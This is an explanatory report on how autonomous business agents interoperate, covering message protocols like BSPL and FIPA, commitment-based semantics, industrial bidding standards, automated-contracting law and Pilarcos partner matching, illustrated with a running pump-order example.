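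They then planted an error, so that the delivery message created "paid" instead of its own piece of information. The checker found that the exchange could get stuck, because if the payment arrives first, the sales agent already knows "paid" and may no longer send a message that creates it. It also found that both agents could create "paid" at the same time, possibly with different values.

Each piece of information can have only one value per order, so if "accept" and "reject" both create a piece of information called "decision", the purchasing agent can't send both. Resending an order with the same order number is also harmless, because it gives the sales agent no new information. Messages can arrive out of sequence because the payment also carries the order number and item, so the sales agent could ship when it receives the payment, even if the order hasn't arrived yet.

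BSPL does not prevent every conflict. Suppose the supplier may withdraw its offer, the manufacturer may accept it, and both messages create "decision". The agents could send these messages at the same moment. Singh acknowledges that there is no general solution to this, but software can check that only one party controls the decision.

### What the firms gain

Singh sees many sequences in business as just conventions. Customers pay first in a fast-food restaurant and last in a traditional one, although either could work the other way round. BSPL can express such a convention if the firms want it, for instance by requiring "paid" before delivery. But a protocol that fixes the sequence from the start imposes it on every order.

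The flexible version lets the supplier ship at once to a customer of twenty years and wait for payment from a new one, using the same protocol for both. The supplier can also change its mind about a customer without asking anyone to rewrite software. The manufacturer might pay early when it has cash to spare. Singh (2025), in *Social Computing and Decentralized AI*, argues that a prescribed flow of control suits the inside of one program but is impossible between autonomous parties, because neither controls the other. That seems too strong, since firms do agree on fixed sequences, though they give up some discretion by doing so.

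The same freedom brings back the second kind of deadlock. The 2025 paper includes sample code for a purchasing agent that pays only for orders whose shipment has arrived. If the supplier's sales agent ships only after payment, the two agents will wait for each other forever. The protocol allows both policies, and the checker would still approve the protocol because it assumes that an agent will eventually send a message it is free to send. A session type would have exposed the conflict if each firm had written its real policy into its type.

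Firms have to choose between a fixed sequence of messages and a flexible protocol. A fixed sequence prevents the deadlock but also rules out many harmless ways of doing business. A flexible protocol leaves the sequence to the firms' policies, which they have to compare separately. Reminders can at least bring a deadlock to someone's attention. Chopra and colleagues describe a policy under which the seller's agent sends the buyer a daily reminder about a shipment until the buyer pays, up to five times.

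BSPL is still mainly a research language. Its developers rate three of their tools as stable and the others as beta or alpha. They admit that BSPL is low-level, comparable to an assembly language, since designers have to invent items like "decision" just to keep two messages apart. They designed Langshaw as a higher-level language from which software generates the BSPL. In July 2025, Chopra (2025) told a World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) mailing list on agent protocols that the approach was suitable for standardisation, and pointed to several working prototypes.

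### ebXML and RosettaNet

Industry addressed message order well before the current agent protocols. Around 2000, two large efforts, ebXML and RosettaNet, published standard descriptions of how firms exchange business documents. Such a description is called a choreography. It covers the messages that pass between partners but not what happens inside each firm. In orchestration, a central program directs the steps inside one firm.

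ebXML came from the United Nations body for trade facilitation and OASIS, a standards consortium. Svirskas, Wilson and colleagues, in *Adaptive Support of Inter-Domain Collaborative Protocols using Web Services and Software Agents*, describe the component that enforces an ebXML choreography. It sits between a firm's internal software and its partners, and checks whether each message has the right format, came on time and came in the right sequence. A delivery notice for an order that the supplier never accepted would fail the last test.

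Svirskas and colleagues also noted that if programmers build the choreography into each firm's services, every partner must reprogram its services whenever the choreography changes. They proposed replaceable components that translate between the shared choreography and each firm's own operations.

RosettaNet, a consortium of electronics firms, published a catalogue of short choreographies for tasks such as placing an order or announcing a shipment. In the purchase-order choreography, the buyer sends an order and the supplier replies with an acceptance or a rejection, within set time limits. Ordering, shipping and invoicing are separate processes, so the partners still have to agree on how to sequence them. Without that agreement, the deadlock over payment and delivery could arise between two of these processes.

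RosettaNet and ebXML both survive, though not quite as their founders planned. The standards body GS1 US took over RosettaNet, whose formats remain in use in the electronics industry. The most successful part of ebXML was its messaging layer. A simplified version called AS4 carries electronic invoices and orders on the European Peppol network. The ebXML language for choreographies was used much less, and the W3C stopped work on a similar language for web services, WS-CDL, before it became a full standard. Firms evidently found it easier to adopt a common way to deliver documents than one to describe whole processes.

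### Bidding between factory components

*Language for I4.0 components* (2020), Part 2 of guideline 2193 from the German engineering associations VDI and VDE, applies the idea of the contract net to factories. "I4.0" stands for Industrie 4.0, the German programme for networked manufacturing. A component is a machine or other asset together with its "asset administration shell", a standardised digital description. The guideline contains two bidding protocols, and its stated purpose includes legally binding value chains across company borders.

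Universität Magdeburg's *Specification Testbed "AAS networked"* (2019) describes an early implementation. A component that needs a hole drilled sends a call for proposals. Other components check whether they can do the job, whether they are free and what it would cost. They can send a proposal, refuse, answer that they don't understand the request, or stay silent. The first component picks a proposal by price and time.

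The designers separated vocabulary, message structure and interaction protocols into three levels. They left out the rules a component uses to set its price or pick a winner, because firms compete on those. The first version of the test bed had no real machines attached.

VDI/VDE's guideline is still current, but industry has not widely adopted its bidding procedure. According to *Analysis of Asset Administration Shell-based Negotiation Processes for Scaling Applications* (Dietrich, Lechler and Verl, 2026), components that negotiate on their own initiative are still a research subject. Dietrich and colleagues found no common standard or open-source implementation of the negotiation, and earlier trials had involved only a handful of components.

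They therefore simulated larger systems, with up to 256 providers and 512 requesters. Each job took about 20 seconds, and bidders had five seconds to reply. With two jobs per provider, a perfectly organised system would need about 50 seconds (Dietrich and colleagues put it at 30). The largest runs took up to 360 seconds. Requesters also had to repeat their calls about four times on average with 128 providers, compared with once in small systems.

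One likely cause of the delay is that offers are binding. A provider that has made an offer can't safely make another until it knows whether it has won, so it stays out of other auctions. All requesters also prefer the cheapest provider, which creates a queue. The test setup also added some delay, because all the components ran on one machine and took up to 90 seconds to start.

The delays would matter less for a pump order that takes ten days than for a drilling job that takes 20 seconds. But binding offers cause the same difficulty at any speed. A supplier with exactly 500 pumps in stock might bid on Monday, with an answer due on Tuesday. Until then, it has to turn down every other large call or risk owing 1,000 pumps.

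## What makes an agent able, willing and bound to do what it is asked?

A supplier can follow an interaction protocol exactly and still refuse a manufacturer's order for 500 pumps, because the protocol permits refusal. Its answer depends on whether it can supply the pumps in time and whether its own rules allow the sale. If it accepts, the manufacturer also needs to know what the supplier owes and what happens if it fails to deliver.

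### Capability and policy

The Helsinki group's "willingness" covers both capability and policy, but an agent has to check them in different ways. Capability is a matter of fact. Suppose the supplier receives an order for 500 pumps, has 300 in stock and can assemble 40 a day. It will have all 500 after five days, so it can meet a ten-day deadline but not a three-day one. If it has already promised 200 of the stocked pumps to another customer, assembly will take the full ten days and leave no time for transport. The sales agent therefore has to check the supplier's other promises as well as its stock.

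Policy is the owner's choice, and it can rule out an order that the supplier could easily fill. The supplier might give its sales agent these rules:

| Kind of rule | Content |
|---|---|
| Permission | The agent may ship before payment to customers of more than five years' standing |
| Permission | The agent may split an order into two deliveries if it tells the customer first |
| Obligation | The agent must answer every order within one working day |
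| Prohibition | The agent must not ship to a new customer who has paid less than 40% of the price |
| Prohibition | The agent must not accept an order above $250,000 without a manager's approval |

If the manufacturer is a new customer and the pumps cost $210,000, the agent may accept the order by itself but must hold the pumps until it has received $84,000.

In Kutvonen's design, a "metapolicy" determines which proposals are routine enough for an agent to answer on its own. The others go to a person, for instance when it is unclear whether a deal would serve the firm's strategy or whether a refusal would harm its reputation.

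### Why "must" does not mean "will"

Deontic logic, which the Finnish philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright put into its modern form in 1951, usually writes O(p) for "p is obligatory". Prohibition and permission follow from it:

- p is forbidden if its opposite is obligatory: F(p) = O(¬p)
- p is permitted if its opposite is not obligatory: P(p) = ¬O(¬p)

For independent firms, the important feature is that O(p) doesn't imply p. The supplier can be obliged to deliver by the 11th and fail to do so, and the logic can represent both facts without contradiction.

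A single program can often enforce its own rules. A database, for example, can refuse to store a negative stock level, so the rule "stock is never negative" is always true there. The manufacturer has no such control over the supplier. If its software treats "the pumps arrive by the 11th" as an obligation, an empty loading dock on the 12th is a violation, and the software can follow whatever the firms agreed for that case. If the software instead treated the delivery as a rule that is always true, the empty dock would contradict its model of the world, and it might have no next step.

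This is why Kutvonen chose deontic rules for Pilarcos. She also uses permissions to mark behaviour as optional and specify what follows from it. Suppose 250 pumps, half the order, arrive on the 6th. If the contract permits split deliveries, the manufacturer's agent pays for those pumps and waits for the rest. If the contract doesn't mention split deliveries, the agent may report a breach.

A contract can't list everything a partner may do. In a position statement in *Research Directions in Agent Communication* (Chopra, Artikis and colleagues, 2013), Jamal Bentahar suggested specifying only what is forbidden, which is generally a much shorter list. That would leave agents a lot of freedom, but a purchase contract must also oblige the supplier to deliver. Otherwise, the supplier could take the deposit and do nothing without breaking the contract.

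### Messages as actions

Agents do much of their business by sending messages, so the rules have to cover messages too. The theory of speech acts, which treats speaking as a way of acting, goes back to *How to Do Things with Words* (1962) by the philosopher J. L. Austin. Austin separated the act performed in speaking, which he called illocutionary, from its effect on the hearer, which he called perlocutionary. When the supplier promises pumps by the 11th, the promise is the illocutionary act. The manufacturer may then book a crew to unload them, which is a perlocutionary effect, but the supplier has made the promise whether or not the manufacturer books anyone.

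The American philosopher John Searle developed speech act theory in *Speech Acts* (1969) and separated the force of an utterance from its content. Chopra and Singh (2012) illustrate this in *Agent Communication* by putting "I inform that", "I request that" and "I promise that" before "the door is open". Similarly, "500 pumps arrive on the 11th" can be a report from the carrier, a request from the manufacturer or a promise from the supplier.

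Searle also listed conditions for a proper promise, including that a sincere speaker intends to do what was promised and that the promise counts as taking on an obligation. The intention is a state of the speaker's mind, while the obligation is a relation between two parties. Designers of agent languages later divided over much the same distinction.

### How FIPA defined "inform"

KQML, an early language based on speech acts, came out of a US defence research programme. FIPA's standard superseded it, but Kampik, Mansour and colleagues (2022) note in *Governance of Autonomous Agents on the Web* that FIPA's work has attracted little attention in recent years.

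FIPA (2002) defines 22 kinds of message by the beliefs and intentions of the agents involved. Each has a feasibility precondition, which has to hold before an agent may send the message, and a rational effect, which is the reason for sending it. For agent i informing agent j that φ is true, they are:

- Feasibility precondition: Bᵢφ ∧ ¬Bᵢ(Bifⱼφ ∨ Uifⱼφ)
- Rational effect: Bⱼφ

Here Bᵢφ means that i believes φ. Bifⱼφ means that j either believes φ or believes that φ is false, and Uifⱼφ means that j is unsure but thinks φ is more likely true or more likely false.

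Suppose the sales agent informs the purchasing agent that the pumps have left the warehouse. The precondition requires the sales agent to believe this and not to think that the purchasing agent already has a view on the matter. FIPA has separate messages, "confirm" and "disconfirm", for receivers that are unsure or mistaken. The rational effect is that the purchasing agent comes to believe that the pumps have left. FIPA doesn't guarantee this effect, because a receiver that distrusts the sender may not believe the message.

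The rational effect formalizes the other sense of "pragmatic interoperability", in which the receiver must use a message as its sender intended.

The precondition is awkward in business. If the sales agent wants to restate the order to catch misunderstandings, but believes that the purchasing agent already knows the terms, FIPA's definition doesn't allow it to "inform" the purchasing agent of them. FIPA also requires agents to be sincere. It acknowledges that an agent might have reasons not to be, such as protecting confidential information, but puts such cases outside the scope of the standard. Suppliers often have such reasons when they negotiate prices.

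FIPA defines agreement in the same terms. An agent that agrees to a request informs the other agent that it intends to carry out the action once a stated condition holds. An intention is based on a goal that the agent keeps until it believes it has achieved the goal or can't. Suppose the supplier agrees to deliver, and on the 5th another customer offers more for the same pumps. If the supplier drops its intention, it no longer fits FIPA's model of a rational agent, but the definition of "agree" doesn't make it owe the manufacturer anything. FIPA's contract net standard does treat an accepted proposal as binding, but its definitions of the individual messages don't explain what binds the bidder.

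### Can a trading partner check what an agent believes?

In 1998, Munindar Singh and Michael Wooldridge both raised the more basic objection that FIPA's definitions make compliance depend on an agent's beliefs, and that a standard is of little use if nobody can tell who complies with it.

Suppose the sales agent reports that the pumps have left when they are still in the warehouse. The agent broke FIPA's rule if it knew they were still there, but not if it relied on a dispatch entry that a clerk had made too early. The manufacturer receives the same message in both cases, so it can't tell whether the agent broke the rule.

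Part of the problem is that the supplier won't show customers its software, but seeing it wouldn't be enough. A sales agent made up of a few dozen rules may have no component labelled "beliefs", and two engineers could reasonably disagree about whether a row in its database counts as a belief. Singh (1999), in *A Social Semantics for Agent Communication Languages*, argued that definitions based on beliefs and intentions are unsuitable for most applications, because there is no uniform way to determine the beliefs of agents that different people built and control. Wooldridge (1999), in *Verifying that Agents Implement a Communication Language*, described the difficulty as a problem of program verification. A tester has to determine whether a program respects the language's defined meanings whenever it sends a message, and nobody knew how to attribute mental states like those FIPA uses to programs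 in general.

Wooldridge also worked out a reply that kept definitions referring to the sender's mind but replaced belief with a kind of knowledge that a tester can derive from a program's possible states. An agent knows φ if φ is true in every possible system state where the agent's memory and position in its program are the same as now.

Suppose the sales agent has a variable called "dispatched", which only a scanner at the warehouse gate can set to "yes", when the last pallet of pumps passes. If the scanner is never wrong, the pumps have left in every possible state where the variable is "yes", so the agent knows in those states that they have left. If a clerk can also set the variable by hand, there is a possible state where it is "yes" while the pumps are still inside. The agent then doesn't know that the pumps have left, even if they have.

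This makes the definition precise, but a tester needs the agent's program and a model of everything that can affect it, including the clerk. Another solution is to define the messages for one programming language, as Moreira, Wooldridge and Bordini (2011) did for AgentSpeak, where an agent's beliefs are explicit entries that a programmer can inspect. Defenders of mental-state definitions can also point out that such definitions help designers decide when an agent should send a message, even if outsiders can't check the result.

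These replies hold up well inside one firm, which can inspect its own agents and choose one language for all of them, but they don't help the manufacturer judge the supplier. The nine researchers who wrote the position statements agreed that meanings in open systems should rest on social concepts rather than mental ones, and that FIPA's definitions are unsuitable there. Several of them had developed the social alternative themselves, so they weren't a neutral sample of the field. Two of them, Andrew Jones and Alexander Artikis, also recall that FIPA asked for proposals without mental states in about 2001 and 2002, received some, and then kept its original approach.

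### Commitments

The main social alternative defines messages by the commitments they create. A commitment has four parts:

C(debtor, creditor, antecedent, consequent)

Under a commitment, the debtor owes it to the creditor to bring about the consequent if the antecedent holds. According to Chopra and colleagues, the parties can create or change a commitment only through explicit communication. Both can therefore keep a record of each commitment, and neither needs to know what the other believes.

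Suppose the supplier offers 500 pumps for $210,000, with a 40% deposit. The offer creates this commitment:

C₁ = C(supplier, manufacturer, $84,000 paid by the 3rd, pumps delivered by the 11th)

The parties can then discharge, cancel, delegate or assign it, as Kutvonen lists for the contracts in Pilarcos. Work on commitments usually adds the other operations in this table.

| Operation | Who does it | Effect | Example |
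|---|---|---|---|
| Create | Debtor | The commitment begins | The supplier makes its offer |
| Detach | Usually the creditor | The antecedent comes true, so the debt is unconditional | The manufacturer pays the deposit |
| Discharge | Usually the debtor | The consequent comes true, so the debt ends | The pumps arrive on time |
| Cancel | Debtor | The debtor withdraws | The supplier backs out |
| Release | Creditor | The creditor gives up its claim | The manufacturer no longer needs the pumps |
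| Delegate | Debtor | Another party becomes the debtor | A sister company of the supplier takes over the order |
| Assign | Creditor | Another party becomes the creditor | The manufacturer passes its claim to a subsidiary |

The firms need to limit cancellation, because the manufacturer could hardly rely on the supplier's promise if the supplier could cancel freely after receiving the deposit. They can agree that the supplier may withdraw its offer until the manufacturer pays, and that a later withdrawal counts as a breach. They need a similar rule for delegation, stating whether the supplier remains responsible if its sister company fails to deliver.

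### From the offer to a breach

The firms also need commitments for the rest of the price and for late delivery. Waiting costs the manufacturer $1,500 a day, so suppose they agree on a daily penalty of that amount.

C₂ = C(manufacturer, supplier, pumps delivered by the 11th, $126,000 paid by the 25th)

C₃ = C(supplier, manufacturer, deposit paid by the 3rd and pumps not delivered by the 11th, $1,500 paid for each day of delay)

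The order could then go as follows.

| Day | Event | Delivery (C₁) | Penalty (C₃) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday the 1st | The supplier makes its offer | Conditional | Conditional |
| Tuesday the 2nd | The manufacturer pays $84,000 | Detached | Conditional |
| Monday the 8th | The supplier asks for more time, and the manufacturer refuses | Detached | Conditional |
| Thursday the 11th | The day ends without a delivery | Violated | Detached |
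| Friday the 12th | The pumps arrive | Violated | Detached, $1,500 due |
| Monday the 15th | The supplier pays $1,500 | Violated | Discharged |

On the 8th, the manufacturer could instead have released the supplier from C₁ in exchange for a new commitment with a later date. Nobody would then have broken a promise, although the pumps would have arrived on the same day.

Writing the commitments out also exposes a mistake in the deal. C₂ obliges the manufacturer to pay the balance if the pumps arrive by the 11th. They arrived on the 12th, so the manufacturer has 500 pumps and no commitment to pay the remaining $126,000. The supplier would surely object, and a court might well agree, but an agent that applied C₂ literally wouldn't pay. The firms should have made the balance depend on delivery, whatever the date, and used the penalty to deal with lateness.

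The two agents can also disagree about the state of a commitment because they see messages at different times. Suppose the supplier withdraws its offer on the 2nd while the deposit is on its way. The purchasing agent sees that it paid in time and concludes that the supplier owes it pumps, but the sales agent sees that the offer was withdrawn before any payment and concludes that it owes nothing. In his contribution to the position statements, Amit Chopra reports that he and Singh formalised the operations on commitments in a way that avoids such disagreements, and he argues that shared software should apply these rules so that individual programmers don't have to. A simpler precaution is for the supplier to give up the right to withdraw before the 3rd.

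Commitments also make a fixed list of message types less important. Chopra and Singh point out that a standard, general meaning for "request" or "agree" seldom suits a particular business, so developers add their own meanings and don't document them. Chopra and Singh recommend defining each application's messages by the commitments they create. An "accept" could then create a duty to pay a deposit in the pump trade but reserve a truck at no charge in freight.

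### What commitments leave open

Frank Dignum, another of the nine, objects that commitments only shift the problem. Outsiders can establish what an agent has committed to do, but they can infer little about what it will do, because the link between commitments and behaviour is undefined. This seems right, but the problem is smaller than the one with beliefs, because the manufacturer can at least show that the supplier broke a promise. Dignum also thinks that flexible, meaning-based communication takes more computation than a fixed protocol and is worth using mainly in open systems that keep changing. Two firms that repeat the same order every month may not need it.

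Policies can conflict with commitments. Suppose the supplier's management decides on the 5th that new customers must pay the full price before shipment. The sales agent now owes the manufacturer a delivery that its owner has ordered it not to make. C₁ identifies the debtor but doesn't determine which rule the agent should follow. Kutvonen expects such contradictions. The negotiation compares only the policies the partners have spelled out, and a firm can change its policies later without consulting anyone. The new policy doesn't cancel the supplier's commitment, so management has to choose between making an exception and paying the penalty.

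When more organisations are involved, their agents have more rules to reconcile. Kampik and colleagues describe a patient who is registered at a clinic in one country and wants a vaccination near his current home in another. The agents have to combine both countries' eligibility rules, which may conflict and may change whenever a new variant appears. The researchers found that norms, policies and preferences were not yet basic building blocks of agent systems on the web.

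A firm may also want to keep its policies private. If customers knew that the supplier accepts a 40% deposit, none would offer 60%. Kutvonen lets each partner refuse a collaboration without revealing why, but a manufacturer that receives an unexplained refusal can't tell whether a larger deposit would help. The supplier can hint at this without publishing its rule, for example by replying that it would accept the order with better payment terms.

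The penalty, C₃, is itself a commitment, so the supplier can break it too. The firms could add a penalty for not paying the penalty, but eventually the supplier needs a reason to comply other than another promise, such as the threat of lost orders, a damaged reputation (which Pilarcos uses) or legal action.

Jones and Artikis doubt that commitments are enough for every kind of interaction, and suggest that some also need concepts such as institutional power. At an auction, for example, anyone can say "the auction is open", but only the auctioneer can open it by saying so. Similarly, when the manufacturer's purchasing agent sends an acceptance, the supplier has to know whether that agent has the power to spend $210,000 of the manufacturer's money.

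### Promises between workstations in a bus factory

NetMan, a Canadian research project, built a system for coordinating manufacturers around commitments. A typical commitment is to deliver a certain product to a certain place by a certain date. *A Commitment-Oriented Framework for Networked Manufacturing Co-ordination* (Cloutier, Frayret and colleagues, 2001) describes a network of "centres", each with its own software agent. A centre can be a supplier, a department or a single workstation, so the same methods apply inside a firm and between firms.

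The centres obtain commitments from each other through three kinds of structure.

- **Conventions** apply to every centre. They cover general matters such as how to express a need, accept an offer or deal with a lost message.
- **Agreements** apply to a small group, usually two centres. They specify what each may commit to, which conversations lead to a commitment, how to measure performance and what to do when something goes wrong.
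- **Transactions** are the actual conversations that take place under these rules, together with the commitments and actions that result.

The most useful part for the pump order is how NetMan handles problems before a deadline has passed. When a centre notices that a job is running late, it first looks for its own solution, such as speeding up another step, without having to tell its partners. If that fails, it can ask another centre for help, perhaps by borrowing a worker under an existing agreement. If it still can't finish on time, it tells the centre waiting for the job, and the two work on a solution together. For some problems, the agreement requires the centre to go straight to this last step.

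Under such a rule, the supplier would have warned the manufacturer on the 8th that the pumps would be late. The manufacturer could then have rescheduled its crew or bought pumps elsewhere. With only a commitment, the manufacturer could not establish until the 11th that the supplier had broken it.

The project's prototype modelled part of the production network of Prévost Car, a bus manufacturer in the Volvo group. An agent for the assembly line obtained commitments from agents for the workstations. The workstation agents dealt with their own suppliers and could swap jobs or workers when somebody was absent. The real factory had two lines of 15 workstations each and more than 500 suppliers. The prototype shows that the design can run, but not that it improves deliveries, because Cloutier and colleagues report no figures on delays or costs and leave larger experiments for future work.

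NetMan also relies on more goodwill than the pump order does. It requires the centres to respect their agreements, keep their commitments and report trouble at once. This is reasonable for workstations in one factory, but an independent supplier might hide a delay until the last moment, hoping to catch up. Cloutier and colleagues state that their approach doesn't deal with the legal side of contracts, so a manufacturer facing such a supplier would need a remedy from elsewhere.

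### When an agent's promise binds its owner

A commitment in an agent's records isn't automatically a contract that a court will enforce. The manufacturer might argue that it never agreed to buy anything, because its software sent the order and no employee saw it.

The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) drafted rules for this situation. The UN Information Service (2024) announced that the commission had adopted its Model Law on Automated Contracting in July 2024. The model law covers contracts made with artificial intelligence, "smart contracts" and transactions between machines, and supplements existing laws on electronic transactions. The UN General Assembly adopted its resolution *Model Law on Automated Contracting* (2024) without a vote on 4 December. A model law is a template, so it binds nobody until a state enacts it.

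Article 7 of UNCITRAL's *Model Law on Automated Contracting* sets rules for deciding whose action it is when an automated system acts. If the parties to a contract have agreed on a procedure for deciding this, that procedure applies. Otherwise, the action belongs to the person who uses the system for that purpose. That person can't deny that the action is theirs "on the sole ground that the outcome was unexpected".

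Suppose the purchasing agent misreads a production plan and orders 5,000 pumps instead of 500. Article 7 attributes the order to the manufacturer, because the manufacturer uses the agent to buy pumps. This is so even if a software company wrote the agent and nobody at the manufacturer expected such an order. The manufacturer may still be able to avoid being bound by the order, because Article 7 leaves in place other legal rules about the consequences of an action, which could include a country's rules on mistakes in contracts, and Article 8 deals separately with unexpected actions. A supplier that had sold this customer 500 pumps a year for twenty years would be wise to confirm an order for 5,000 before shipping it.

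The model law thus avoids the problem that Singh and Wooldridge found in FIPA's standard. To decide whose order it is, a court has to find out who used the agent and for what purpose, not what the agent believed or intended. Business records can usually show the user and the purpose, though these may be harder to establish when one platform runs agents for many firms.

Because agreed procedures take priority, firms can also use them to make private limits effective. The supplier's rule about orders above $250,000 is internal, so a customer who receives an acceptance for $300,000 cannot know that the agent exceeded its authority. If the two firms agree beforehand that acceptances above $250,000 count only with a manager's signature, the limit becomes part of their procedure. Newer payment protocols use signed mandates for a related purpose, to record what an owner has authorised an agent to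 spend.

Other bodies have since built on the model law. The Commonwealth's Model Law on Digital Trade (2025) covers automated contracting (Cambridge International Law Journal) and aims to make UNCITRAL's newer model laws easier to adopt (Slaw, *Commonwealth Model Law on Digital Trade*). In the same year, the European Law Institute adopted model rules on digital assistants that make contracts for consumers. Another of its projects is closer to the pump order. In *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions*, Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner (2026) are drafting terms for firms to put into their own contracts. The institute had not yet approved their May 2026 draft.

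Such terms could help the manufacturer and the supplier even in a country that hasn't enacted the model law. The firms could sign a short framework contract stating which systems may place and accept orders, up to what amount, and how either side can report an error. People would have to negotiate and sign it once, and the agents could then place and accept individual orders under it.

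## How do the three levels work together over the life of a collaboration?

The Helsinki group designed Pilarcos to check technical, semantic and pragmatic interoperability with shared software, from the first search for partners to the end of the contract. Firms could instead settle their differences at each level one at a time by hand, but they would have to start again whenever a partner changed.

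Pilarcos helps firms find each other, reach an agreement and notice when one of them departs from it. Each firm still runs its own business, packing, shipping and paying with its own systems.

### What firms publish before they look for partners

Every Pilarcos collaboration follows a business network model, a published template that lists the roles in a joint activity, the interactions between them and the rules they share. A model for the pump order could have the roles of manufacturer, supplier and carrier. A model can also link several processes. *Second decade on Collaborative and interoperable computing, CINCO* (Kutvonen, 2014) gives an example in which the buyer in a purchasing process must also be the payer in the payment process. Other rules stop one firm from holding certain roles together. *Service-oriented middleware for managing inter-enterprise collaborations* (Kutvonen, Ruokolainen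 and colleagues) gives the example that a firm that needs outside supervision may not act as its own supervisor.

Designers check a model for deadlocks and other faults before they publish it. If a draft made the supplier wait for payment before delivering and the manufacturer wait for delivery before paying, the designers could fix the deadlock once, so that firms using the model later would not each have to. A model can also leave some choices open, such as whether the customer pays in advance.

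A service type describes a class of services, such as selling industrial pumps. It specifies the operations, the documents and the concepts they refer to, the permitted order of messages (as session types) and the attributes that every provider must state. A service offer is one firm's claim to provide a service of that type, with the firm's own values for those attributes, such as a deposit of at least 40%.

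Public repositories store all three kinds of description. When the supplier submits an offer, the repository compares it with the service type and publishes it only if the two match. This checks only the description, not the supplier. Kutvonen, Ruokolainen and Metso, in *Interoperability middleware for federated business services in web-Pilarcos*, treat an offer as binding but acknowledge that their software can't ensure that it is truthful. They rely on the threat of lost credibility to keep firms honest, and on outside testing and certification for firms that want more certainty.

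Two services can also work together when their types differ if somebody has registered a suitable converter, such as a component that changes euros to dollars in the messages they exchange. The repository records such relationships between types when designers publish a type, because comparing types during a search would take too long.

### Who checks what, and when

The populator is a public service that searches the offers for a set of firms to fill the roles in a model. Each firm has a private network management agent, which negotiates for it and handles contract matters, while its purchasing or sales agent does the business itself. Once the firms agree, they create an eContract, and each firm's monitors compare the messages it sends and receives with that contract. Reputation records carry experience into later collaborations.

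| Step | Level checked | Who checks | Information used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing an offer | Technical, semantic | Repository | Public |
| Searching for partners | Technical, semantic, published part of pragmatic | Populator | Public |
| Negotiating | Mainly pragmatic | Each firm's network management agent, or a person | Private, plus the draft contract |
| Setting up the contract | Technical | Network management agents and local systems | Shared among the partners |
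| Operating | All three | Each firm's monitors | Contract and private policies |
| Handling a breach | Any level, depending on the fault | Network management agents, or people | Contract and private judgement |
| Terminating | No new check; partners report their experience | Each partner | Private records and shared reports |

The group's papers differ, mostly in wording, on what the populator does in the search step. Kutvonen, Metso and Ruohomaa (2007), in *From trading to eCommunity management*, write that it does not consider willingness at all and leaves that to the negotiation, while later papers count pragmatic interoperability among the things it ensures. Even in the 2007 paper, though, the populator compares published policies. It can establish that a supplier's stated deposit is acceptable to a manufacturer, but not that the supplier wants this manufacturer as a customer.

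### Sixty possible groups of partners

Suppose a purchasing association starts a search on behalf of several manufacturers and leaves all three roles open. Four manufacturers, three suppliers and five carriers have published offers, so there are 4 × 3 × 5 = 60 possible groups.

| Firm | Message channel | Counts delivery time in | Deposit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer 1 | X | Calendar days | Pays up to 50% |
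| Manufacturer 2 | X | Calendar days | Pays up to 30% |
| Manufacturer 3 | X | Working days | Pays up to 50% |
| Manufacturer 4 | Y | Calendar days | Pays up to 30% |
| Supplier 1 | X | Calendar days | Wants at least 40% |
| Supplier 2 | X | Working days | Wants at least 40% |
| Supplier 3 | Y | Calendar days | Wants at least 40% |
| Carriers 1, 2 and 3 | X | Not relevant | Not relevant |
| Carriers 4 and 5 | Y | Not relevant | Not relevant |

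This is a constraint-satisfaction problem, in which software has to choose a value for each of several variables so that every constraint holds. The variables here are the manufacturer m, the supplier s and the carrier c, and there is one constraint for each level:

- Technical: channel(m) = channel(s) = channel(c)
- Semantic: days(m) = days(s)
- Pragmatic: minimum deposit(s) ≤ maximum deposit(m)

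Channel X has three manufacturers, two suppliers and three carriers, which make 18 possible groups. Channel Y has one manufacturer, one supplier and two carriers, which make two more, so 20 groups pass the technical constraint. Of the six pairs of manufacturer and supplier on channel X, three count days the same way, which leaves nine groups. The pair on channel Y also agrees, so its two groups remain, making 11. Manufacturers 2 and 4 won't pay a 40% deposit, which removes another five groups.

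| Constraints applied | All groups | Groups with Manufacturer 1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 15 |
| Technical | 20 | 6 |
| Technical and semantic | 11 | 3 |
| All three | 6 | 3 |

The last column is closer to normal use, in which the firm that starts the search fills its own role first. Manufacturer 1 can buy only from Supplier 1 but can choose among three carriers. If a converter between calendar and working days were registered, the semantic constraint would exclude nobody, 12 groups would pass instead of six, and Manufacturer 1 could also buy from Supplier 2.

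The semantic constraint works here only because the designers of the service type foresaw the difference and made every firm state how it counts days. If the type had asked only for a delivery time, both firms could have entered "10 days" and passed the check. The same applies to the pumps without motors, so the populator can't compensate for a poorly designed service type.

### How the populator searches

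The populator uses forward checking to avoid listing all 60 groups. It tentatively puts one firm into a role and marks the offers for other roles that no longer fit. If it starts with Manufacturer 1, it can rule out Supplier 3 and Carriers 4 and 5 because of the channel, and Supplier 2 because of the days. It then adds Supplier 1 and Carrier 1 and has its first proposal.

If the populator starts with Manufacturer 2, Supplier 3 fails on the channel, Supplier 2 on the days and Supplier 1 on the deposit. No supplier is left, so the populator drops Manufacturer 2 without trying any carrier.

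The firm that starts the search can exclude particular firms and limit the search time or the number of proposals. It can also supply a utility function, which scores each offer between 0 and 1:

U = w₁f₁(a₁) + … + wₙfₙ(aₙ)

Here aᵢ is an attribute such as price, fᵢ converts it to a score, and the weights wᵢ add up to 1. The populator tries high-scoring offers first, but this doesn't guarantee the best group. Suppose one supplier scores 0.9 and works only with a carrier that scores 0.3, while another scores 0.8 and works with a carrier that scores 0.9. The populator starts with the first supplier and forms a group that scores 1.2, although the other would have scored 1.7. A manufacturer that asks for several proposals and ranks them itself is more likely to find the better one.

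### Negotiating in private

The manufacturer's network management agent sends its preferred proposal to the other firms. *Inter-enterprise Collaboration Management in Dynamic Business Networks* (Kutvonen, Metso and Ruokolainen, 2005) describes a procedure in which the candidates elect a coordinator in the first round. The coordinator sends everyone the whole draft, and each candidate agrees, refuses or makes a counter-offer. The coordinator then merges the counter-offers into a new draft and sends it out, repeating this until everyone agrees or the negotiation fails.

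The coordinator can choose any deposit that both firms' policies allow, and it settles the remaining technical choices in the same way. For example, if the candidates support different sets of channels, it picks a channel that appears in every set.

The firms keep their reasons private, and nobody tells the populator which proposal they accepted. This is sensible, because a public search service would otherwise need to know which firms distrust each other. Kutvonen and colleagues give the example of a subcontractor that wants to hide its distrust of a large vendor.

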